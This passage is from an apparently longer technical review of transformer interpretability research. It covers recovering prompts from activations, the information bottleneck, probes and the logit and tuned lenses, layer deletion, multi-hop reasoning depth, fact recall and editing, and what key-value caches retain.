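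If every prompt has its own vectors, it should be possible to work backwards from the vectors to the prompt. Nikolaou and colleagues did this with an algorithm called SipIt, which uses the vectors at all positions in one layer. The vector at the first position depends only on the first token, so SipIt tries tokens until the model produces a matching vector. It keeps that token and repeats the search at each later position in order. It uses gradients to choose which tokens to try first.

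SipIt recovered all 100 of its 20-token test prompts exactly from the activations of GPT-2 small, in an average of 28 seconds. Trying tokens in random order took more than an hour. In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) reran SipIt on 100 ten-token prompts and also recovered all of them. Their own method, which chooses a token only after a continuous search ends, recovered 97.5% of 200 prompts. Its mistakes were mostly common function words, whose embeddings have many close neighbors.

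These results are weaker evidence about the last vector, because at each position SipIt already has the earlier tokens and must identify only one more. It never extracts a whole prompt from a single vector. Nikolaou and colleagues say this is possible in principle but leave an efficient method to future work.

### How much fits in one vector

The theorem also assumes that activations are real numbers with infinitely many digits, but computers often store each one in 16 bits. A vector of 4,096 activations then has 4,096 × 16 = 65,536 bits. Specifying an arbitrary token from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes log₂ 50,000, or about 15.6 bits, so the vector can hold about 4,200 arbitrary tokens. Beyond that length, there are more possible prompts than possible vectors, so some different prompts must share a vector.

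Most of those prompts are gibberish. Ordinary text is more predictable, so it needs fewer bits per token. At 3 bits per token, one vector would have room to distinguish most realistic prompts of up to about 22,000 tokens. Many current models accept more than 100,000 tokens, so for the longest prompts the last vector can't contain all the information in the prompt. Each additional token adds its own vector with another 65,536 bits, so the activations as a whole don't have this problem.

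Counting the possible vectors gives only an upper limit on how many prompts a model can keep distinct. Similar prompts have similar vectors, so rounding may merge them long before the model runs out of possible vectors. Von Strauss found no collisions after rounding activations to 8 bits, but a small number after rounding them to 4 bits, mostly in deeper layers. The hardest pairs of prompts also became more difficult to separate as the context got longer. Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions after rounding a model's weights to 4 bits, but this is a weaker test because a model with coarse weights can still compute finely graded activations.

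### The information bottleneck

If a trained transformer keeps nearly all prompts distinct, it isn't learning by discarding information about its input. An influential theory had proposed that neural networks do learn this way. According to the information bottleneck principle, a good representation T keeps as much information as possible about the answer Y and as little as possible about the input X. Formally, it minimizes

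I(X;T) − β·I(T;Y)

where β sets how much the answer matters relative to compression.

In *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (2017), Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby measured both terms in small networks with tanh units and 4,096 possible inputs. They divided the range of each unit's activation into bins and treated activations in the same bin as equal. The layers gained information about the answer early in training, then lost information about the input during a much longer second phase. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby argued that random noise in the training updates caused this compression and that the compression helped the networks perform well on new inputs.

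Saxe and colleagues (2018) replied in *On the Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* that the apparent compression came from using tanh units and sorting their activations into bins to measure information. Suppose a unit receives 1 for one input and 2 for another. Its activations are tanh(1) = 0.76 and tanh(2) = 0.96, which fall into different bins if each bin is 0.1 wide. If training triples the unit's weight, the activations become tanh(3) = 0.995 and tanh(6) = 0.99999. Both now fall into the top bin, so the measured information drops even though the activations still differ.

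ReLU has no upper limit near which activations can cluster, and Saxe and colleagues generally saw no compression in ReLU networks. They also found networks that performed well on new inputs without compressing. When they removed the noise by computing every update from the full training set, tanh networks still compressed. These results left little support for the idea that noise causes compression or that good performance requires it.

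Part of the original observation held up in a different form. In *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, Goldfeld and colleagues (2019) added a small amount of noise to each unit, which makes nearby activations actually hard to tell apart. Information about the input then fell when activations for the same class moved closer together. The binned measurements had been detecting this clustering, which can make a class easier to identify without destroying any differences within it.

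Nikolaou and colleagues make a similar point about transformers. If the residual stream preserves the prompt, learning can't consist purely of compression from one layer to the next, and the layers must mostly be changing how the information is arranged.

### What a limited reader can extract

Mutual information assumes an ideal reader with unlimited computing power. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, replaced this reader with a limited one. First choose a family V of allowed predictors, such as all linear probes. Let H_V(Y|X) be the lowest average prediction error, in bits, that any of them can reach when given X, and let H_V(Y) be the lowest they can reach without it. The usable information is

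I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

If V contains every possible predictor, usable information equals mutual information. If Y is a number and V contains only linear predictors with a fixed amount of random error, usable information is proportional to the share of the variance that the best predictor explains. Researchers therefore measure the information usable by a linear predictor when they report how much variance a linear probe explains, as Gurnee and colleagues did for the character count.

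Usable information doesn't obey the data-processing inequality. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message that unlimited computation could decode. It has as much mutual information with the sender's plans as the original text, but a reader who can't break the code learns almost nothing from it. Decrypting the message adds no mutual information but greatly increases the information that reader can use.

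The exclusive-or network shows the same thing on a small scale. If the four phrases are equally likely, the network contains the following amounts of information, in bits:

| Place in the network | Which phrase it is | Whether it is positive | Whether it is positive, for a linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Before ReLU | 1.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Hidden layer | 1.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Score | 1 | 1 | 1 |

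The total information falls from 2 bits to 1 because the first matrix maps "good" and "not bad" to the same vector, and the final score is also the same for "bad" and "not good". The input already determines whether the phrase is positive, but a linear probe can't use any of that information before ReLU. The probe's scores for the two positive phrases always add up to the same total as its scores for the two negative ones, so the best it can do is assign every phrase a probability of one half.

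A linear probe can still classify three of the four phrases correctly by labeling every phrase except "bad" as positive. However, it gives its highest score to "not good", the one it gets wrong, so on average its probabilities are no better than guessing. A probe's accuracy can therefore overstate the usable information.

How much information in a representation is usable depends on what reads it as well as on the representation itself. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that a highly nonlinear encoding can contain a lot of information but little that is usable. In *Architecture Before the Formula*, Rosario Freytes (2026) proves that two encodings can both preserve every difference between inputs and still differ in what a fixed set of later components can recover. In a transformer, an attention head at "is" can directly use information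 stored at "France", but an MLP block at "is" can't.

The last matrix multiplication in a language model is the unembedding, which turns the final vector into a score for each possible next token. Training minimizes the error of the resulting prediction, so it increases the information about the next token that the unembedding can use from that vector.

### Which layers are easiest to read

One way to follow usable information through a model is to use simple readers at every layer for the same task. In *Layer by Layer* (2025), Skean, Arefin and colleagues did this with 32 tasks, including classifying, clustering and ranking texts. The models included Pythia and Llama 3, which are transformers that predict the next token; BERT, an older transformer that sees the text on both sides of each token; and Mamba, which isn't a transformer.

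In nearly every task, some intermediate layer did better than the last one, and the best layer was often near the middle. The average improvement ranged from 2% to 16%. Choosing the best of many layers after seeing the results slightly favors the intermediate layers, but this seems unlikely to explain the larger differences.

A plausible reason is that the last layers prepare the vector for the unembedding. A text's topic may be easy to read in the middle of the model and less prominent later, when the next word matters more. Results from image models fit this explanation. In four vision transformers, accuracy rose all the way to the last layer, but in a fifth, which predicts the next patch of an image much as a language model predicts the next token, it peaked in the middle. This evidence is limited because only one of the models makes that kind of prediction.

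Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, looked for changes in the shape of the activations. They ran many 20-token passages through five models from 2022 to 2024, including Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, and collected the vectors at each passage's last position. All five models had 32 layers and 4,096-dimensional vectors. For each layer, they estimated the intrinsic dimension, the number of independent quantities needed to describe a point's position among its neighbors.

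The estimate used the distances between neighboring points. In d dimensions, the number of points within a distance r grows roughly as rᵈ, so the distance to the 20th nearest point should be about 2^(1/d) times the distance to the 10th. This ratio is 1.41 in two dimensions and 1.07 in ten.

The intrinsic dimension was roughly in the tens, far below 4,096. In four of the models, it rose to a peak that began around layer 6 or 7 and was mostly over by layer 20. In the fifth, OPT-6.7B, the peak lasted from about layer 17 to layer 23. The peaks were much smaller for shuffled text and absent in untrained models, so they seem to reflect something the models learned about language. Around the peak, probes for grammar and meaning began to do reasonably well, as did classifiers for sentiment and toxicity.

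Cheng and colleagues also found that passages with neighboring vectors at the peak were often far apart in the first layer. This shows that the model changes which passages are close together. Their conclusion that the peak layers no longer contain the information in the initial representation goes too far, because the injectivity results suggest that the information is still there.

Skean and colleagues seem to contradict this picture, since they found that Pythia's activations were most compressed in the middle layers. But the two papers measured different things, and Nikolaou and colleagues measured a third:

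| Study | Vectors compared | Quantity | Change with depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skean and colleagues | All tokens of one prompt | Entropy of the variance across directions | Dips in the middle in Pythia |
| Cheng and colleagues | Last tokens of many different passages | Intrinsic dimension | Peaks early or in the middle |
| Nikolaou and colleagues | Last tokens of 1,000 versions of one prompt, each with a different final token | Intrinsic dimension | Falls from about 21 to 16 in GPT-2 small |

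All three can be true together. The token vectors within one prompt may become more similar as they take in the same context, while the vectors for different passages spread out in more directions.

Information can still be present when entropy is low. Suppose a prompt has ten perpendicular token vectors of equal length, so the variance is spread evenly over ten directions. If one vector becomes 30 times longer than the others, it accounts for 99% of the total squared length, and the entropy drops to the equivalent of about 1.1 equal directions. The ten vectors are still perpendicular, and a linear probe can read all of them as before.

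### What a successful probe leaves open

Researchers added the classifiers in these studies, and the model's own components may not use the information that the classifiers detect. In the exclusive-or network, we could add a third hidden unit, h₃ = ReLU(x₁), and give it a weight of 0 in the final score. A linear probe on the hidden layer would then detect "not" perfectly, but changing h₃ would never affect the score.

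Some successful probes don't even show that a representation contains the intended property. In 4,096 dimensions, a linear probe with an offset can fit any labels, including random ones, on up to 4,097 points in general position, so its accuracy is informative only on examples it wasn't trained on. Even a probe that does well on new examples may rely on a related property. If the false statements in a dataset contain "not" more often than the true ones, a probe for truth can do well by detecting negation.

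A failed probe also doesn't show whether later layers can use the information. A linear probe fails at the input of the exclusive-or network, even though that input contains all the information required by the two ReLUs that follow.

Few directions in a real transformer are likely to be as isolated as h₃, because an MLP block has so many units that nearly any change to the residual stream will affect some of them a little. The model's use of a feature is therefore mostly a matter of degree, which interventions can measure but a probe's accuracy can't.

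## How the work is spread over the layers

Every layer adds to the residual stream, and the model computes its prediction from the total. The logit lens is one way to see when the prediction takes shape. It takes the vector at a middle layer, applies the model's final normalization, and multiplies the result by the unembedding matrix. This gives a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, as if the remaining layers had added nothing.

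Researchers first used the logit lens on GPT-2 in 2020. In the earliest layers, the highest-scoring tokens were often nonsense, or at best words of roughly the right kind. By the middle of the model, the final prediction was usually among the leading candidates, and later layers mostly reordered them. After "model with 175", for example, an early prediction was "million" and the final one was a comma. But some predictions formed late. When a passage repeated a phrase ending in "plasma", that word ranked first only in the last few layers.

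The logit lens depends on a direction meaning the same thing in the middle of the model as at the end. This is plausible because all layers add to the same residual stream, but the model's early predictions need not lie along the directions that the unembedding uses.

Suppose the stream has three dimensions, and the unembedding uses the first coordinate as the score for "Paris" and the second as the score for "Lyon". At a middle layer the vector is (0, 1, 3), so the logit lens gives "Lyon". A later MLP unit then reads the 3 and adds (3, 0, −3), which makes the vector (3, 1, 0) and the prediction "Paris". The information needed to predict "Paris" was already in the third coordinate at the middle layer, but the logit lens couldn't detect it because the unembedding ignores that coordinate.

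*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found that the logit lens failed to give plausible predictions for some models, including BLOOM and GPT-Neo. Its alternative, the tuned lens, first applies a linear map and an offset to the vector. Researchers train these separately for each layer to match the model's final output. In the example, the map could add the third coordinate to the first and so predict "Paris" straight away. With this correction, the predictions usually converged smoothly, and their error fell from layer to layer.

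The two lenses can give very different results on the same model. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni, 2026) compared them on eight models from the Qwen2.5 and OLMo 2 families. In roughly the first fifth of the layers, the logit lens ranked the model's final prediction first at only about 1% of positions, while the trained lens did so at 20% to 35%.

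The higher figure doesn't show that the model had already computed a prediction by that point. A trained lens is a kind of probe, so it may perform computation that the model itself performs only later, as in the example. It can also use simple associations to predict the next token from the current one alone, having learned, for instance, that "States" often follows "United".

### Deleting and swapping layers

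Each layer adds its output to a running sum, the residual stream, so a researcher can delete a layer by skipping its addition. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, deleting any single layer except the first barely raised perplexity. Earlier work had found the same robustness in image networks that keep a running sum, but not in those that don't.

Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, tested this more fully on four GPT-2 and four Pythia models, with 12 to 48 layers. They deleted each layer in turn, and separately swapped each pair of neighboring layers, while the models processed text from a sample of a million tokens. The altered models kept 72% to 95% of their original predictions without retraining, and models with more layers were more robust.

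The models were more sensitive to changes in their first and last layers. Deleting or swapping the first layer ruined the predictions, perhaps because that layer works as an extension of the embedding. Swapping the last two layers did similar damage in Pythia but much less in GPT-2. In the middle layers, swapping two did less harm than deleting one, which suggests that neighboring layers often don't depend on each other's results. This fits Wang's finding that connections between heads often skip several layers.

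Lad and colleagues proposed that the models work in four stages:

1. Detokenization: the first layers combine nearby tokens into words and names. Attention to the previous five tokens is strongest here.
2. Feature engineering: the model works out properties of the text, such as its sentiment or the place it describes, while the logit lens shows little progress towards the next token.
3. Prediction ensembling: from about the midpoint, many MLP units each raise the scores of particular tokens. These units are most common about 85% of the way through.
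4. Residual sharpening: in the last layers, units that lower the scores of particular tokens outnumber those that raise them.

To support the third stage, Lad and colleagues trained probes to predict whether the next token would end in "-ing". Probes that used several of these units did better than any probe that used only one. The stages remain tentative. They describe averages over many tokens, their boundaries are blurred, and Lad and colleagues expected particular kinds of token to be processed in more individual ways.

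### What robustness to deletion shows

Deleting a single layer usually has only a mild effect on the output, which suggests that a typical layer makes a small change rather than performing an indispensable step, and that other layers make partly similar changes. Suppose three layers each add 1 to the score for "Paris", and the only other candidate, "Lyon", has a score of 1. Deleting one of the three lowers the probability of "Paris" from 88% to 73%, but "Paris" is still the most likely token. Deleting all three makes "Lyon" more likely than "Paris".

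A test that counts only the most likely token would show no effect from deleting any one of these layers, although together they determine the answer. Other components can also make up for a deleted layer, and the test then measures how well the model recovers and understates what the layer normally does. Still, the effects that Lad and colleagues found weren't negligible. If a model keeps 72% to 95% of its predictions after losing one layer, 5% to 28% of them change.

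Robustness also depends on the task. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) describes an earlier study in which removing half of a model's layers had little effect on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge but a larger effect on math. It reports that all the papers on such interventions found math to be an exception.

### Do later layers build on earlier ones?

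For this reason, Csordás and colleagues mainly used math problems to test whether deep models build later results on earlier ones. Most of their experiments used Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers, and ten examples from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems.

Csordás and colleagues skipped one layer at a time and measured how much the outputs of all later layers changed. Skipping a layer in the first half changed them substantially. Skipping one in the second half had much less effect on later layers, and almost none on the model's processing of later tokens, apart from a few layers at the top. Yet the second-half layers were about as important as earlier ones for predicting the current token. Around the middle of the network, the logit lens's predictions also began to match the final output. The researchers concluded that the second half mostly refines the current prediction and doesn't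 produce intermediate results for reuse.

The way layers wrote to the residual stream also changed around the midpoint. The first layers tended to strengthen the existing stream. The layers from there to the midpoint tended to write vectors that pointed partly against it, which would erase some of its contents. Layers after the midpoint tended to strengthen it again. This is some evidence that erasure is common in a large model, although Csordás and colleagues warn that superposition makes the angles between these vectors and the stream hard to interpret.

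Csordás and colleagues report that models don't use more of their depth on harder problems. They calculated a depth score, the average layer number weighted by each layer's effect on later tokens. If only layers 10 and 30 had an effect, and their effects were equal, the score would be 20. A model that works through a problem's steps in successive layers should have a higher score on problems with more steps. But the score didn't rise with the difficulty of competition math problems or with the number of facts the model had to combine to answer a question.

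Another test, on Llama 3.1 8B, replaced the vector at one token with an uninformative average, at one layer after another, to find the layer up to which the model needed it. In calculations with several steps, all the numbers mattered until about the middle of the model and hardly at all afterwards. The numbers for later steps should have mattered until deeper layers than the others, since the model can't use them before it has the earlier results.

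These tests don't rule out other explanations. The depth score used 20 examples per level. It measured only effects on later tokens, so it would not count extra work that late layers did for the current token alone. Harder math problems also tend to have longer written solutions, and a model can spread extra steps over those tokens instead of over more layers.

The architecture doesn't seem to prevent a model from using more depth. When Csordás and colleagues examined small transformers trained from scratch on math, all of them used more layers for later steps. The effect was stronger in MoEUT, a design that reuses the same layers, but MoEUT wasn't always more accurate than a standard transformer. When the models learned to predict only the answers, MoEUT reached 63% accuracy on calculations longer than those in training, and the standard transformer reached 48%. When they also learned to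 predict the questions, MoEUT reached 36% and the standard transformer 41%.

### Phases and a busy middle

Two papers from 2026 describe a more definite division of labor, though neither contradicts Csordás and colleagues as directly as it may seem to.

Lombardo and colleagues used the trained lenses to divide each model into three phases. For every layer, they found the directions in the residual stream that the lens corrected most strongly and measured how similar these directions were in neighboring layers. The similarity rose over about the first 20% of the layers, stayed nearly level for 59%, and fell over the last 21%. They interpret the three phases as introducing candidate tokens, choosing among them, and writing the chosen token in a form the unembedding can decode.

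The number of phases is partly built into the method, which looks for one boundary in each half of the model. A curve that rises, levels off and falls fit the data well, but Lombardo and colleagues based their interpretation on correlations, without interventions. The results on model size are more informative. In larger Qwen2.5 models, about nine of every ten added layers went to the middle phase, compared with about six in OLMo 2. This agrees quite well with Csordás and colleagues, who found that activations in Qwen 2.5 14B were easiest to predict from layers at the same relative depth in the 1.5B model, as if the larger model had spread the same work over more layers.

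Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, argue that abstract reasoning is concentrated in the middle layers. They worked mainly with Qwen3-8B and recorded the length of each attention head's output vector at every step while the model answered ten GSM8K questions. They then looked for pairs of heads whose lengths together gave information about the next step that neither gave alone. The heads that scored highest on this measure were mostly in the middle layers. A single length omits nearly everything about a head's output, so this measure alone is weak evidence of reasoning.

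The other tests give stronger evidence. In one, the model read patterns such as "cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil", which follow the same rule with different words. A probe trained to recognize the rules in one vocabulary worked best on the other in the middle layers, where the words themselves were harder to identify. In Gemma 3 12B, removing heads starting with the high-scoring ones lowered accuracy more than removing them at random, and removing the low-scoring heads lowered it least.

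Zhang and colleagues also repeated several of the layer-skipping tests and found the largest effects from middle layers. This supports the idea that the middle does more than polish a prediction, but they didn't test whether harder problems use deeper layers, which is the main point in dispute. (Whether the J-space occupies a similar band of layers is a question for a later section.)

### Serial depth

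A component can use only results that are already in the stream, so each step that depends on a previous one needs a later component, and usually a later layer. Serial depth is the length of the longest chain of such steps. A longer prompt gives a model more positions to work on in parallel but doesn't lengthen the chain, because a layer can't use the output of a higher layer at any position. One forward pass of an 80-layer model allows at most 80 layers of dependent work for a prompt of any length.

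Writing out the reasoning removes this limit. Each token the model writes goes back in at the first layer, so a 100-token answer allows up to 8,000 layers of computation in sequence. But only the chosen token returns to the first layer. The activations that produced it remain available only to higher layers.

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, studied serial depth with two-hop questions, which require a model to look up one fact in order to look up another. For "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", their results suggest the following sequence:

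1. In early layers, the model works out at "Imagine" that the performer is John Lennon.
2. In middle layers, attention heads copy this result to "is".
3. In later layers, the model works out at "is" that Lennon's spouse is Yoko Ono.

The order matters because different layers have different weights, so a fact may be available only in some of them. Suppose a 32-layer model can look up Lennon's spouse only in layers 5 to 20. If "John Lennon" reaches the last position by layer 14, six suitable layers remain. If the name arrives at layer 21, the model can't answer, even though it would correctly answer a question about either fact alone.

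To find out when each entity appeared, Biran and colleagues used Patchscopes, a method that inserts an activation into a second prompt, which leads the model to describe what the activation represents. They excluded questions that a model could answer without the song's title or without the word "performer", because it might be guessing. They also compared correct answers with failures in which the model knew both facts separately. The following averages are for Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers:

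| Entity and position | First layer, correct answers | First layer, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Intermediate entity (Lennon) at "Imagine" | 8.9 | 11.9 |
| Intermediate entity at "is" | 14.3 | 15.3 |
| Final answer (Ono) at "is" | 13.5 | 17.2 |

The averages cover only the cases where Patchscopes found the entity, so the answer can seem to appear at "is" before the intermediate entity does. In this model, the first hop finished about three layers later when the answer was wrong. The evidence is weaker across all six models that Biran and colleagues tested. When the answer was wrong, the first hop finished later in four of them, though by only 0.2 layers in one, and slightly earlier in the other two.

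A more direct test was to give the model extra layers. Biran and colleagues took the vector from a later layer, inserted it at the same position in an earlier one and let the model continue, which in effect repeats the layers in between. For each model and position, this corrected 32% to 66% of the wrong answers. The result supports their explanation, but they counted a success if any combination of layers worked. A 32-layer model has 496 such combinations, so some of the successes may be luck. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) also describes evidence that later layers often fail to use the intermediate entity even when the model has found it. (A later section covers experiments that replace an intermediate result with a different one.)

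These results are compatible with the claim that models don't use extra depth for extra steps. When Llama 3 70B answered correctly, the intermediate entity first appeared at layer 27 on average and the final answer at layer 31, both in the first half of its 80 layers. The two hops can therefore happen in sequence and still leave the second half of the layers to turn the answer into a prediction.

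### How many hops fit in one pass

Longer questions don't always follow this sequence. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, applied Patchscopes to questions with up to four hops. On four-hop questions in Llama 3 8B, the final answer first appeared at the last position at layer 4.2 on average, before the first intermediate entity appeared at the question's subject, at layer 5.6. They didn't find this reversal on two-hop questions.

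The reversal is consistent with the rule about serial depth. If the answer appears before an intermediate result, the model must have found the answer without using that result. Liu and colleagues suggest that early layers recall many related entities at once, including the answer, and that later attention heads select among them.

Their counts show how often two older models answered correctly when the models knew every fact involved. GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, correctly answered 44% of two-hop questions, 27% of three-hop questions and 19% of four-hop questions. Llama 3 8B correctly answered 59%, 41% and 41%. If every hop used up scarce layers, four-hop questions should be harder than three-hop ones, so Llama's equal scores on the two suggest that some of its answers came from shortcuts.

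Such shortcuts are a general problem in these tests. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues give the example of asking a model which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The model might answer "United States" simply because her name and the country often occur together in its training data.

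*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) avoided this by training models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on invented facts. The models failed to combine two invented facts in a single pass but could combine an invented fact with a real one, possibly because real facts appear in many contexts during training and are therefore learned in more layers. The experiment doesn't establish this explanation.

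Models trained from scratch also do poorly on two-hop questions. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested whether models could follow one link in a text and then retrieve a birth year, a task on which guessing is right a third of the time. Transformers with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, were right about 50% of the time, and adding 500 tokens of background text removed most of their advantage over guessing. Every other type of model stayed within five percentage points of guessing. None of these experiments included a frontier model from 2026, so they don't establish how many hops the largest current models can do in one pass.

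## How information is spread over token positions

A transformer's activations form a grid, with one column for each token position and one row for each layer. For "The capital of France is" in a 32-layer model, the grid has five columns, each with an embedding at the bottom and 32 vectors above it. Each vector above the embeddings depends on the one directly below it and, through attention, on vectors in the row below at earlier positions. Information can therefore move only up through the layers and forward to later positions.

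What the model computes about "France" in layer 10 can reach "is" in layer 11 or above, but not layer 5 at "is" or any layer at "capital". Adding more text doesn't change the first five columns. A question can therefore affect how the model processes a long document if it comes before the document, but not if it comes after.

### The key-value cache

Earlier columns never change, so the software that runs the model doesn't need to recompute them for every new token. It stores the keys and values from every layer and position in a key-value cache. To process a new token, the model computes one new column, whose attention heads read the stored keys and values.

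Suppose a model has 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions, and each layer produces 4,096 numbers for keys and 4,096 for values per token. The cache then holds 32 × 2 × 4,096 = 262,144 numbers per token, 64 times as many as one residual-stream vector. At 16 bits per number, a context of 100,000 tokens takes up about 52 gigabytes. Many models save memory by sharing keys and values between heads. In gpt-oss-120b, where groups of eight heads share them, the cache holds at most 36,864 numbers per token, which is still 12.8 times as many as one of that model's residual-stream vectors.

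These counts don't measure how much information the cache contains about the prompt. By the data-processing inequality, the cache can't contain more information about the prompt than the tokens do, but it stores that information in many partly processed forms that later positions can use directly.

### Does the last vector contain everything?

The model computes the next token from the vector at the last position alone, which is why people sometimes say that this vector summarizes the whole text. The injectivity results give some support to this description, because they show that in principle the vector identifies any prompt of moderate length. But the vector doesn't have to hold the prompt in a usable form.

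The vector that leaves the top layer is used only to produce the scores for the next token. No attention head reads it, because heads read only the vectors that enter their own layer. Training therefore optimizes this vector only for predicting the next token, and the model can fetch anything else from the cache later. For example, when a model starts copying a phone number from a long email, this vector needs to represent only the first digit. At the next position, a head can attend to the email again and fetch the second.

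All later positions can also use the vectors lower in the column, because the keys and values computed from them remain available. A position can therefore contain a lot of information unrelated to its own next token, and names are the best-studied example.

### How older models recalled a fact

To complete "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle", a model has to combine several tokens into one name. GPT-2 splits "Needle" into "Need" and "le", so "le" is the first position where the whole name is available. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, found that this position matters most among those in the name. They used causal tracing, a form of activation patching with three runs:

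1. Run the model normally and record all its activations.
2. Run it again with random noise added to the embeddings of the name, which usually ruins the answer.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore one activation to its value from the first run. If "Seattle" becomes more likely, that activation carried information about the answer that later layers could use.

Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single vector at the last token of the name, in layer 15, recovered 8.7 of those points. When Meng and colleagues restored only the outputs of MLP blocks at this position, they recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs.

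They also tested whether the MLP blocks were necessary there. They restored a vector in one of the lowest layers but held the later MLP outputs at that position at their noisy values. The restored vector then lost its effect, so a clean copy of the name was not enough without the later MLP blocks.

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, worked out more of the sequence, using about 1,200 facts each for GPT-2 XL and GPT-J:

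1. Early MLP blocks add many attributes at the last token of the name. Geva and colleagues applied the logit lens there and took the 50 highest-scoring tokens. In the upper layers, nearly half were words associated with the subject, such as "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark" for Iron Man. Removing the outputs of ten early MLP blocks at this position reduced that share by about 88%, while removing attention outputs reduced it by less than 30%.
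2. Information about what the prompt is asking for reaches the last position. When the researchers blocked attention from there to the words outside the name, over a range of layers, the probability of the answer fell by 35% to 45%.
3. In higher layers, attention heads at the last position extract the requested attribute from the name. Blocking attention to the name in these layers lowered the probability by up to 60%.

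In this example the name comes before the words that ask for a city, so the vector at "le" can't depend on them. This makes it useful for the model to compute many attributes in advance. Attention made the correct answer the top-scoring token in at least one layer for 68.2% of the GPT-2 queries, compared with 31.3% for MLP outputs. In those attention cases, the answer had ranked only about 1,000th on average in the name's vector.

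Attention heads that extract an attribute can also add knowledge stored in their own weights. In 30% of the cases where attention extracted the answer in GPT-2, a head's weights alone linked one of the name's tokens to the answer.

### Does causal tracing find where a fact is stored?

Meng and colleagues concluded that MLP blocks in the middle layers store facts, and they tested this by editing a fact. Their method, ROME, adds a rank-one matrix to the second matrix of an MLP block. The added matrix responds to a direction that the subject's name activates and outputs a vector that makes the model give a different answer, such as "Paris" for the location of the Space Needle. These edits worked well, which seemed to confirm the conclusion.

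*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) reports that, for 652 facts in GPT-J, editing did not work best where tracing had located each fact. At layer 6, where edits are usually made, editing success had a correlation of −0.13 with the tracing effect. Across all the layers tested, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

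ROME's high success rate may partly explain this. On average, it achieved more than 96% of the possible improvement at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for the tracing results to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across these tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation in editing success on average, and the tracing results never explained more than another 3.2%.

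Hase and colleagues suggest that tracing shows where activations carry information about the answer, while editing shows where a change to the weights can override it. Because every layer adds to the same running sum, a strong edit in one layer can outweigh the contributions of several others. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that the fact was stored at that layer. The mismatch between tracing and editing results also doesn't undermine what tracing showed about activations at the last token of the name.

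Later evidence suggests that the role of the name's last token holds across more models than the role of the MLP blocks does. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) applied similar interventions to several model families. In the Qwen-based models, the early attention layers contributed more than the MLP blocks at that token.

### What survives when the original tokens are gone

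If later positions absorb information from earlier ones, some of that information should remain after the original tokens leave the cache. *Thinking Outside the Box* (DeLise and Cromelin, 2026) tested this by limiting the cache to 512 positions. Whenever a new token arrived, the software discarded the oldest keys and values but didn't recompute the remaining ones, which could still reflect the discarded text.

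Each layer can carry information forward this way by up to 511 positions, so 32 layers could in principle carry it 32 × 511 = 16,352 positions. A model might not use this path, however.

Each prompt contained a secret code, followed by unrelated text about things like trees and roads, and ended with a request for the code. An answer counted as correct if the right code scored highest among four candidates, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. For comparison, the models processed only the last 512 tokens from scratch.

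The experiments revealed two routes. In the first, the cache still holds the code but not the phrase that identified it as the secret. The model computed the code's keys and values while that phrase was available, so they can still mark the code as the secret. When the code came first in the last 512 tokens, accuracy averaged 95.8% over five models, compared with 40.2% when the models processed those tokens from scratch.

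In the second route, the code has gone too, and the answer has to come from the keys and values of later words. The models differed greatly here:

| Model | Code 2 tokens before the last 512 | Code 10 tokens before the last 512 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 30% | near chance |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 35% | near chance |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79% | 56% |
| Mistral 7B | 95% | 89% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 98% | 96% |

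These distances are short enough that the first words of the question, which is about ten tokens long, could still attend to the code directly and pass it on. A third experiment is more convincing because it placed the code 32 to 256 tokens before the last 512, out of reach of every word in the question. The code could reach the question only through the unrelated text in between. Muse Glimmer, a Meta model from 2026, averaged 95.4% and Mistral averaged 54.2% when the instruction and the code were less than a full window of 512 tokens apart. With at least 512 tokens between the instruction and the code, Muse Glimmer averaged 62.9% and Mistral 39.9%, and the other three models were close to chance.

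Mistral and Muse Glimmer both have layers that attend only to a window of recent tokens, and training with these layers may have led them to pass information along. But the five models also differ in size and training, so this comparison can't establish the cause. DeLise and Cromelin also announced in their prompts that a secret code was coming, and a model might not preserve a detail that isn't marked as important. They measured only the models' answers, so they don't know which positions carried the code.

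### Summaries at punctuation marks

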